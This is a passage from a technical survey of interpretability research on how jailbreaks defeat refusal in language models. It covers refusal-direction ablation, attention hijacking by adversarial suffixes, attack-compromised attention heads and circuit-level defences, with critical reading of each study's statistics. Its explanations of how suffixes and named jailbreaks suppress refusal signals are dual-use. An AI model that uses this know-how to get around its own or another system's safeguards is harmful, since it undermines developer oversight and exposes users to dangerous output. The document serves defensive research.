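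Removing the refusal direction may still be a strong enough attack to be useful in training. In Yu and colleagues' tests on models without extra training, it succeeded more often than any of the four prompt attacks. On Llama-3-8B, removal succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the best prompt attack. This supports the weaker claim that removing the direction is a strong attack to train against and takes little compute.

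### More than one refusal direction

The same gradient search produced the main challenge to the idea of a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone, built from N directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to each other:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0.

With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight would push towards compliance. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though more slowly in larger Qwen models.

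A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose all refusal ran along (1, 0). The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, yet removing either one would halve the refusal signal, which might be enough to stop a refusal. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the team found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but removing either one in early layers weakened the other in later layers.

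They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the activations leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several such directions that controlled refusal, each weaker than the last. On Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together broke more refusals, and removing four or more broke more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

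Prompts can suppress at least one of these extra directions. When the team ran a suffix search with an added term that rewarded suppressing that direction, the resulting suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, close to the rate from removing the direction directly.

These results also call for caution, because the team judged the independent directions partly by whether they beat random vectors and ran the combined removal on one small model. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which limits how distinct the mechanisms can be. Those answers came from steering the model with the difference-in-means direction. But the main finding does not depend on the exact number of mechanisms, and a defence that protects one direction may leave others for an attacker to use.

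Some evidence from outside jailbreak research supports this. Developers sometimes add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its style or behaviour, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the refusal direction from the steering vector does not fully restore safety. Its method instead learns which direction reduces safety.

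Having several refusal directions could also help a defender if an attack had to suppress all of them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse through many directions and then measured how far jailbreaks suppressed the first five. GCG lowered all five by only 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered two of them by 53 to 58% and the other three by 25 to 45%, so some of the refusal signal always remained. Removing all ten directions found during training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. The paper suggests that the model had also learned to refuse in non-linear ways that a search for directions cannot detect. If so, the training made refusal more robust but also harder to locate, and therefore harder to keep repairing by inspection.

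*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a few pairs close to perpendicular. The paper treats the directions as distinct, but a cosine of 0.5 also indicates substantial overlap, because two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero. The paper's steering tests also point to overlap, since all the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this similarity to a shared core of refusal features, with category-specific features mostly affecting how the model words its refusal.

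### Recognising harm and refusing

The difference-in-means formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, but the model usually refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. The resulting direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, and using more directions does not resolve this ambiguity. Arditi and colleagues did not claim to know which it represents. Some later work groups prompts by how the model responded. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, compares refused with non-refused prompts on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This comes closer to isolating refusal, although the refused prompts are probably still more harmful on average.

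Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing a model's activations at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the last chat-template token after it. They had noticed that removing the template tokens lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 96.0% to 58.9%. They then examined the mistakes of three small open models. At the last request token, activations for harmful requests that the model answered still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse it.

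The team calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so the team needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, where the right answer was "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

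This is stronger evidence than the clusters, because the intervention changed the model's stated judgement. It also suggests that the refusal direction has more to do with the form of the reply. "No" resembles the start of a refusal, so a direction that promotes refusal-like wording would favour it whatever the question. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar split in s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason before answering. Researchers asked the model to classify harmful requests. It declined to help when they steered it away from compliance, but called the requests safe when they steered it away from perceiving harm.

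Jailbreaks differ in how they affect the harmfulness and refusal signals. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, suffixes and templates mainly lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too, so that the request's activations fell among those of harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) reports three patterns as the model reads the prompt. DAN, the role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal.

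The PAIR result appears to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR pushed against the refusal direction. This may be because they derived their direction from harmful and harmless requests, so a fall in perceived harm could look like a fall in refusal. Nobody has yet tested this on the same prompts and models. *HARC* also found that both signals recovered strongly once DAN or PAIR had got the model to start answering, but by then the refusal signal was too late to change the answer. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

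The repair depends on which signal an attack changes. If an attack lowers only the refusal signal, the model still represents the request as harmful, and developers could train it to act on that information or build a detector that reads it directly. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed even as the models began to comply. Training the model to act on this signal, or detecting it, would not help much against persuasion that makes a harmful request register as harmless. Developers would then have to improve the model's recognition of harm, because strengthening the refusal direction would not fix the weakness.

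## How a suffix takes over the end of the prompt

Most measurements of the refusal direction describe the model's state just before it replies, when a jailbreak has already had its effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked earlier, at how a GCG suffix comes to affect that state. They traced its influence to attention at the chat-template tokens, and found that the suffixes contributing the largest share of attention's output at those tokens also tend to work on the most requests.

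### The path from the suffix to the reply

The request comes first, followed by the suffix, the last chat-template tokens and then the reply. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the suffix cannot change the model's vectors at the request tokens. It can only affect the reply through the template tokens, which can take in information from the suffix and pass it on, or through the reply tokens attending to the suffix directly.

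Ben-Tov and colleagues tested which path matters by blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly all the attacks then failed.

This first result is fairly predictable. Blocking the path keeps any information in the suffix from reaching the last template token, where the model predicts the start of its reply. The model should therefore begin much as it would without the suffix, usually with a refusal. The same knockout would stop any suffix that works by changing the first token of the reply.

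In a second, more informative version of the test, the researchers started the reply with an affirmative opening and blocked the same path. The opening no longer depended on the suffix, and the rest of the reply could still attend to the suffix directly, yet most of the attacks failed. The template tokens must therefore carry something from the suffix that the attack still depends on after the reply has opened affirmatively. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' tests, where supplying the opening helped the attacker a great deal but was often not enough.

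The knockout experiments show that successful attacks depend on this path. To test whether the path is also sufficient, the team recorded the attention output at the template tokens during successful attacks and patched it into failed attempts. Most of those attempts then succeeded, although the patch changed the model's activations at only a few tokens.

The patching result is strong evidence of where the suffix acts but weaker evidence of how. Attention output sums contributions from the whole prompt, so the patch copies what the request and the rest of the prompt contributed in the successful run, along with the suffix's contribution. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last template token reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a patch at these positions may copy something close to a finished decision to comply. If so, a patch from a harmless request that the model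 answers might work as well, and the experiment would have identified a point that every decision passes through, not something specific to suffixes.

*AISA* (2026), a study of how models represent harmful intent, found that the outputs of certain attention heads in this part of the prompt, near the last template tokens, separate harmful from harmless requests especially well. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the suffix interferes at the positions where the model would otherwise form the signals that lead it to refuse.

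### The dominance score

Blocking a path shows whether an attack needs it, but not how heavily one suffix uses it compared with another. For this, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. The attention output at the last template token splits exactly into contributions from the suffix, the request and everything else. If c is the contribution of one part of the prompt and a is the total, the dominance of that part is

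D = (c · a) / (a · a).

The dot product c · a is large when the contribution is long and points the same way as the total. Dividing by a · a, the squared length of the total, makes the scores of all the parts add up to 1.

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (−0.5, 0.5), and everything else (0.5, 0.5). The total is (3, 2), whose squared length is 3² + 2² = 13.

| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dot product with (3, 2) | Dominance score |
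|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 11 | 0.85 |
| Request | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.04 |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 13 | 1.00 |

The request has a slightly negative score because its contribution points slightly against the total. Scores can also exceed 1. If the suffix contributed (5, 0) and everything else (−2, 0), the total would be (3, 0), and the scores would be 1.67 and −0.67. The score therefore behaves like a percentage when the contributions point in similar directions, but not always.

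The dominance score takes account of the attention weights that the suffix tokens receive, the lengths of their vectors, and whether the contributions of different tokens and heads reinforce or cancel each other. Adding up the attention weights alone would be simpler but less accurate, because a token with a high weight and a very short vector contributes almost nothing.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other types of suffix. Position alone cannot explain the difference, since any text directly before the template tokens might influence them strongly, and the other suffixes were in the same place. The researchers use the term "hijacking" for this effect, in which the suffix supplies so much of the attention output that the request has little influence on the vector from which the model starts its reply.

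Attention may be part of the reason. In each head, the weights that a token gives to itself and to earlier tokens add up to 1, so extra weight on one part of the prompt has to come from the others. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its weight to the request, 0.2 to the suffix and 0.3 to everything else. If a stronger suffix draws 0.6 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the request's weight falls to 0.25, which halves its contribution. A suffix could therefore weaken refusal just by drawing attention away from the harmful request, even if the suffix carries no information about refusal.

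The suffix might also push directly against refusal. The dominance score doesn't separate these two effects, because it measures how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, regardless of its direction. If the refusal direction in the worked example were (0, 1), the suffix would add 1 to the refusal signal, twice as much as the request does. It would then make a refusal more likely, even with a dominance score of 0.85.

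*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* gives evidence for the direct push. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionately high attention from later tokens. In ordinary prompts, the start-of-text token, punctuation and chat-template tokens are often sinks. The study found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Their contributions to the residual stream lie along the refusal direction and weaken the refusal signal a little more at each layer. Reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%. The typical effect may be much smaller, but the finding held across several models and several methods of making suffixes. It also connects the attention path to the refusal direction, which the dominance score alone does not do.

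### Does dominance explain universality?

Dominance might explain why some suffixes work on many more requests than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between a suffix's universality and its dominance of 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With n items and a difference d between each item's two ranks, and no ties, the formula is

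ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose two rankings of five suffixes match, except that the first and third suffixes change places. Those two suffixes each differ in rank by 2 and the rest by 0, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The correlations in the study are about this strong, but over far more suffixes.

A correlation of 0.55 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample of only 100 suffixes, but it is still fairly loose. If the two measures follow a bell curve, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes would also be the more universal about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Qwen figure would give about 72%. The dominance ranking accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the universality ranking (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Some of the remaining 70% may be noise, because random errors by the judge that scored the answers would weaken the measured correlation.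 Other causes, such as the direction in which a suffix pushes the model, could also account for much of it.

The correlation does not establish that dominance makes a suffix universal. Some searches may have gone better than others, producing suffixes that are both more dominant and more universal. Layer 20 is also late in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. By then the model may already have moved towards complying, and this may make the template tokens attend more strongly to the suffix. Dominance at that layer would then be partly a result of the attack's success.

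The interventions make it more likely that the suffix's dominance plays a causal role. Blocking the path stopped attacks, and weakening suffix sinks reduced their success. Attackers can also use this finding to strengthen attacks, which is further evidence that dominance helps make a suffix universal.

### Turning down the strongest contributions

If successful suffixes depend on unusually strong contributions, a developer might weaken only those contributions. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by scaling down the top 1% of attention contributions while the model was running. This doesn't change the weights, so it needs no further training.

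| Model family | GCG success before | GCG success after | Share of successful attacks that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | about 60% | 9% | about 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 | about 60% | 16% | about 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | about 60% | 24% | about 40% |

The models lost at most about 2 points on measures of usefulness. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and assumes that no failed attack began to succeed.

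The starting rate is the same in all three rows because the researchers fixed it when they mixed successful and failed attacks to make the test set. It doesn't measure how vulnerable the models were, and the rates after the change don't estimate how often an attacker would succeed in practice. The share of originally successful attacks that still worked after the change is more useful. By that measure, the defence worked much better on Gemma than on Llama.

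Even with the Gemma result, an attacker who can try several suffixes has a good chance of success. Suppose five suffixes each worked on a request before the change, and each independently has a 15% chance of still working. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. At Llama's 40%, it is about 92%. The true figures may be lower, because suffixes from the same search method probably tend to fail together.

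The small loss of usefulness is encouraging, because this kind of change could easily have done more damage. Harmless prompts also have a top 1% of attention contributions. For example, a user might paste in a long document and end with an instruction to summarise it in French, and that instruction should strongly influence the reply. The average score could stay high even if the model handled prompts like this one worse. A developer would need to test them separately, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous, before concluding that the loss is acceptable.

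The defence result most clearly supports the first of the five premises. A suffix attack has an internal path that researchers can find, and weakening a small part of what travels along it stops most attacks. The evidence comes from small models (the largest in the survey had 8 billion parameters), and larger models may process suffixes differently. These figures also don't compare the defence with training the same models to refuse the same suffixes, which the fifth premise requires.

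The study also covers only one family of attacks. A GCG suffix is a separate block of text directly before the template tokens, which makes it easy to measure and block. A role play may run through the whole prompt and contain the harmful request, with no obvious boundary between the two. Persuasive rewording replaces the original request. Such prompts might succeed without an unusually strong contribution from any one part of the text, in which case scaling down the top 1% might do little to stop them.

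The researchers tested the defence only on suffixes made without knowledge of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr (2025) argues that results against a fixed set of attack strings are a flawed measure of robustness because the strings aren't adapted to the defence. GCG suffixes may rely on a few very strong contributions only because nothing in the original search discouraged it. If weaker contributions spread across many heads can have the same effect, an attacker who knows about the 1% rule may be able to get around it.

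## Circuits and attention heads behind jailbreaks

Blocking a suffix's path to the template tokens stops most suffix attacks, but a model has hundreds of attention heads that could carry information along that path. Researchers have so far looked for the individual heads, connections and features that suffixes and other jailbreaks depend on. A developer could change these small parts with less risk to the rest of the model, if the researchers have identified them correctly.

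### Five tests for a claimed location

A search method always returns a list of components, even if the behaviour has no particular location. Researchers can check such a list in five ways:

- Necessity: removing the components during a successful jailbreak should make the model refuse.
- Sufficiency: changing only these components, in a run where the model would refuse, should make it comply.
- Faithfulness: the components should reproduce the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off.
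- Random control: the same change to equally many randomly chosen components should have much less effect.
- Harmless tasks: the model should still answer ordinary requests normally after the change.

A location in the model can pass a test for sufficiency but fail one for necessity. For example, if two attention heads can each trigger compliance alone, removing only one has no effect because the other still triggers it. The model's final layer is necessary for jailbreaks but not sufficient, and because it is necessary for every answer, its necessity doesn't help explain jailbreaks. A circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour, depends on its size, since a circuit that contains the whole model reproduces that behaviour perfectly.

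A common measure of faithfulness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of predictions for the next token:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q),

where p comes from the full model and q from the circuit. It is zero if the predictions match and grows as they move apart. If the full model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1, a circuit that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.04. One that reverses the two probabilities has a divergence of about 1.76.

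### Searching 1.6 million connections

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one that receives its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can subtract one component's output from the input to a single later component while leaving it in the inputs to the others.

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP. Mehrbod and colleagues counted 1,592,881 edges in it. Nearly 99% of them lead into the heads, because each head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies.

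The direct way to find the important edges is to cut one, run the model again and see how much the loss changes. That would take about 1.6 million runs for every prompt. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the changes from the gradient:

L(edge cut) − L(edge intact) ≈ (e_cut − e) · ∂L/∂e.

Here e is the vector the edge carries, e_cut is its replacement, and L is the loss on the answer the jailbreak produced. Mehrbod and colleagues set e_cut to zero. Suppose an edge carries (2, −1) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1). The estimate is (−2)(−0.3) + (1)(0.1) = 0.7. Cutting the edge should raise the loss by about 0.7, so the edge supports the jailbroken answer. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

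This fast estimate can be inaccurate because it assumes that the loss changes linearly and considers each edge separately. If two edges can replace each other, both may score close to zero even though the jailbreak needs one of them. The researchers also ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores, so the resulting circuit can include edges that work against the jailbreak.

Subnetwork probing chooses all the edges together. It gives every edge a switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

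E_U [ℒ(f(x; φ ∗ M(U, θ)), y)] + Ω(θ).

The model's weights φ stay fixed. M is the set of switches, θ determines how likely each switch is to be on, and U is the random number used for each draw. The method uses probabilities because gradient descent can adjust them, whereas an on–off switch has no gradient. The first term rewards circuits that still predict the answer y, and the penalty Ω grows with the number of edges kept.

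Mehrbod and colleagues ran both methods on 100 prompts with suffixes from an improved version of GCG. With fewer than 10% of the edges, circuits from edge attribution patching predicted the jailbroken answer poorly, while circuits from subnetwork probing stayed close to the full model. The published curves use a different measure for each method, so they don't show how large the gap is. For their main experiment, the team used a subnetwork probing circuit with 5% of the edges, which is still about 80,000, far too many to inspect one by one.

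### Removing a circuit for one token

The researchers removed the circuit while the model chose the first token of its reply, then restored it for the rest of the answer. For comparison, they started the reply with a random token. The test set had 50 prompts.

| Source of the first token | Refusal rate, hacking and stealing requests | Refusal rate, broader harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.28 | 0.30 |
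| Model without a circuit found using one answer token | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Model without a circuit found using three answer tokens | 0.48 | 0.80 |

According to the paper's abstract, removing the circuit cut attack success "by up to 80%". That figure matches the 0.80 in the last row, but a random token alone produced refusals 30% of the time. The circuit therefore accounts for at most 50 percentage points on the broader requests and 20 on the hacking requests. With 50 prompts, refusal rates of 0.48 and 0.28 correspond to 24 and 14 refusals. Rates of 0.36 and 0.28 correspond to 18 and 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

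A random token is also a weak comparison. Mehrbod and colleagues report that the model without its circuit almost always produced the same output, often one that led to "I cannot". Forcing every reply to begin with "I" might have worked just as well, since Qi and colleagues had shown that a reply's opening strongly affects what follows. A better control would remove 80,000 randomly chosen edges, but the paper doesn't report one. Some of the sample answers were also garbled. One began as a refusal and then repeated the same two words, and another just repeated "Sure".

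The circuit does well on faithfulness, at least for the opening of the answer, and partial evidence suggests it is necessary. The lack of a test on harmless requests matters more than usual here, because if the damaged model begins nearly every reply in the same way, it may also begin its replies to harmless requests with a refusal.

Mehrbod and colleagues also drew a much smaller circuit, with 0.05% of the edges. Its most important components responded to tokens from the system prompt, the request and the suffix. The researchers take this as evidence that safety and instruction-following compete inside the model. The evidence is weak because components with no special role in jailbreaks might also respond to all three.

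### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

A different approach starts from the refusal direction and works backwards to the heads that feed it. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its input. If W is the head's matrix, x its input and r the refusal direction, then

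(Wx) · r = x · (Wᵀr).

The vector Wᵀr is therefore the direction in the head's input that adds to refusal in its output. Suppose a head turns the input (a, b) into (2b, a), and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). The head adds 2b to refusal, so Wᵀr is (0, 2).

Yin and colleagues started at layer 12 of Llama 3 and layer 14 of Llama 2, where they had found the clearest refusal direction. They calculated the matching direction for every head in that layer, added these up to get a direction for the layer below, and repeated this down to the first layer. The calculation leaves out the MLPs, which are not linear. As printed, it also leaves out the residual connection, through which an early head's output can reach layer 12 directly. The traced directions are therefore a rough guide to what each head contributes.

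The team then scored every head on three sets of prompts: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the same harmful requests that succeeded. To see whether a head responded differently to two sets, they calculated how far its scores overlapped:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx,

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the scores. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never meet. The team kept heads whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. Among these, some also changed markedly under attack, again with an overlap below 0.5. Yin and colleagues call them "adversarially compromised" if the attack lowered their contribution to refusal and "safety-aligned" if the attack raised it. "Persistent heads" is a more neutral name for the latter.

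In Llama-3-8B, 21 of the 416 heads examined were compromised and 17 were persistent. Another 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little under attack. Llama 2 had 20 compromised and 19 persistent heads out of 480. More than 60% of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, while the persistent ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama 3 has 21 compromised heads at the paper's cut-off of 0.5, but 7 at 0.4 and 45 at 0.6, so the 21 heads are not a natural group. The paper reports that its main conclusions hold across this range, which may well be true.

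To test whether the compromised heads affect refusal, the researchers took harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted 0.8 times the traced direction from each compromised head's output at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3, attack success rose from about 0% to 95.0% when they changed eight of these heads and to 99.5% when they changed the full set. Changing 21 random heads in the same way gave 4.0%. On Llama 2, attack success was 83.7% with the compromised heads changed and 10.2% with random heads changed.

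This is the best evidence so far that a few heads can produce jailbreak-like behaviour. The experiment passes the sufficiency test and includes a random control. The control is imperfect because the formula doesn't give the traced directions a common length, so it may push some heads much harder than others. Random heads are also a weak comparison, since most heads probably have little to do with refusal. Pushing the 80 stable heads in the same way would show more clearly whether the effect is specific to the compromised heads or whether any refusal-related heads can produce it.

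The experiment doesn't show that real jailbreaks need these heads, and Yin and colleagues say that attacks may also use other routes. To test whether the heads are necessary, researchers could take successful jailbreaks, restore the compromised heads to their values on the original request, and count how often the model refused again. Yin and colleagues found that answers stayed coherent and on topic after the intervention, but they leave a full set of capability tests to future work.

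The evidence on the persistent heads is more modest. Applying the same subtraction to them during attacks lowered average activation in the middle layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. These heads evidently sustain part of the signal, but most of it must come from elsewhere.

The team also split each head's score by the tokens that contributed to it. The words of the harmful request affected compromised and persistent heads about equally. The difference came from the text the attack added, which lowered the compromised heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the persistent heads' scores by about the same amount.

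The paper concludes that attacks bypass refusal without erasing the model's recognition of harm, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal can stay high during a jailbreak. But the persistent heads may respond mainly to the attack's own text, and so detect the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. Putting harmless requests into the same attack templates would help distinguish the two. If the heads detect style, the detector that Yin and colleagues built from a wider set of such signals could miss attacks written in ordinary prose.

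The sample also limits how far the results generalise. The researchers ran about 10,000 attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken one. That left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. The results describe only the few attacks that succeeded, and averaging over them can hide differences between kinds of attack.

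### Late heads, and refusals that give way

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, looked for the components that write refusals and agreements into the output. They chose one token to represent refusal and one to represent agreement, such as "Sorry" and "Sure" for Llama-2-7B. The score of a component with output o is

score = o · u_refuse − o · u_agree,

where u_refuse and u_agree are the vectors that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for those two tokens. A positive score means that the component makes "Sorry" more likely relative to "Sure".

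*JailbreakScope* found that in Llama-2-7B, head 14 of layer 21 contributed most to refusal and head 4 of layer 26 contributed most to agreement. Yin and colleagues could not have found either head because they examined the same model only up to layer 14. *JailbreakScope*, however, tends to give early heads low scores because it counts only a component's direct contribution to the output. The two papers probably describe different stages of one process, in which early heads feed the refusal signal and late heads turn it into words. Nobody has yet tested this by suppressing the early heads and measuring the effect on the late ones.

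He and colleagues compared seven kinds of jailbreak, five of which appear in the table below. The figures are for Llama-2-7B and are scaled so that 1 is the head's usual activation on harmless requests for the agreement head, and on harmful requests for the refusal head.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
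| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz (evolved templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The paper's numbers for this model don't support its claim that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement to different degrees. GCG and PAIR activated the agreement head but left the refusal head fully active. AutoDAN had almost no effect on the agreement head. DeepInception clearly suppressed refusal and strengthened agreement. So did ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which are not in the table. They fully activated the agreement head and cut the refusal head's activation to 0.38 and 0.48, respectively.

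The GCG result also seems to conflict with earlier findings that suffixes push activations against the refusal direction, but the two measure different things. The refusal direction describes the whole residual stream, to which many components contribute, so a single late head can stay active while the total falls. When He and colleagues converted a GCG prompt's activations into words at each layer, agreement and refusal words both appeared among the top five, and agreement words took a large lead in the last few layers.

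This evidence is descriptive by the opening tests. The scores identify heads that write refusal-like words, but they do not show that blocking the agreement head would stop a jailbreak. The paper also reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, across five models, between changes in these heads and how "safe" a separate classifier rated a jailbreak. Some of this correlation is built in, because the researchers used the classifier's direction to choose the two tokens and then used those tokens to choose the heads.

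*JailbreakScope*'s more distinctive contribution is to follow the model through its answer. Some jailbreaks make the model agree at once, while others make it apologise and say that it cannot help before it helps anyway. He et al. found that the classifier rated prompts that led to an initial refusal as less safe than prompts that got an immediate answer, even when both had changed the heads by the same amount. The model seems to still partly recognise the initially refused requests as harmful when it begins to write.

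In one example, the refusal head stayed inactive throughout a DeepInception answer, and the activations looked like those for a harmless request. In another, the refusal head was strongly active at the start of an AutoDAN answer, and the model wrote a refusal. The head then became inactive, and the model began to give useful help.

The fading refusal signal does not by itself explain why the model complied. This head mostly writes apologetic words, so its activity should fall once the apology is written. In the paper's example of an ordinary refusal, the head was also most active near the start, yet the model never complied. Something else must separate the two cases. Researchers could look for it by keeping the head active after the apology and checking whether the refusal then holds.

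Experiments that change or measure only the first token will miss these delayed jailbreaks, because they count a response that starts with "I cannot" as a refusal even if the model complies later.

### From heads to features

Even an accurate list of heads has limited value as an explanation, because a head can do several unrelated jobs. Some researchers therefore break activations down into features, which are directions that they hope correspond to single concepts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

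f = φ(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The vector f records how strongly each feature is active, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and φ is a non-linear function. Training keeps x̂ close to x and most entries of f at zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, drew graphs of how features influence one another in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. An edge from feature i to feature j has the weight

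w = (∂u_j / ∂a_i) × a_i,

where a_i is the activation of feature i and u_j is the input to feature j. The team built one graph for a harmless prompt and another for an attack on a related subject, then compared them. They measured rerouting by multiplying the weights along each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless graph and calculating how much the products changed in the attack graph.

Four of 30 attacks succeeded. Rerouting correlated with success (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). Three other measures, including the number of suppressed features, were not significantly related to success. Four successes are too few to support a strong conclusion, and one of the four answers opened like a typical refusal.

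The paper's larger problem is that its features don't reproduce the model on their own. The graphs include error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to capture. The divergence from the real model was 0.0014 with these terms and 46.96 without them. Adding back everything that is missing would make almost any set of features look faithful. The graphs also cover at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers, so they cannot include the late heads that *JailbreakScope* identified.

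To test whether the attacks depended on the new features, Wagle and colleagues set the three strongest in each successful attack to zero. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. They nevertheless write in the abstract that targeted interventions made the model more robust. On 500 further pairs with unrelated subjects, the rerouting measure was exactly zero every time, because the two graphs no longer shared any paths to compare. They attribute this to a limit of the measure, which seems right, but it leaves their main finding without independent confirmation.

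### The smallest change that restores refusal

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method that pairs each successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same harmful request, which the model refused. Because both prompts have the same subject, differences in the activations are more likely to come from the jailbreak than if the subjects differed. LOCA then looks for the smallest set of features it must change to make the model refuse again.

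It works in four steps:

1. Match every token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
2. For every pair of a token and a feature, estimate how much copying that feature's value from the plain request would move the model's first-token prediction towards the one it made when it refused.
3. Make the single most effective change.
4. Recalculate all the estimates and repeat.

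The estimate uses the same shortcut as edge attribution patching. For token i and a feature with direction v, it is

d = (∇KL(p_refused ‖ p_jailbroken) · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbroken) · v).

The first factor measures how sensitive the prediction is to the feature at that token, and the second measures how far the feature would move. On Llama, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true effects, but they were less accurate in the earliest layer tested.

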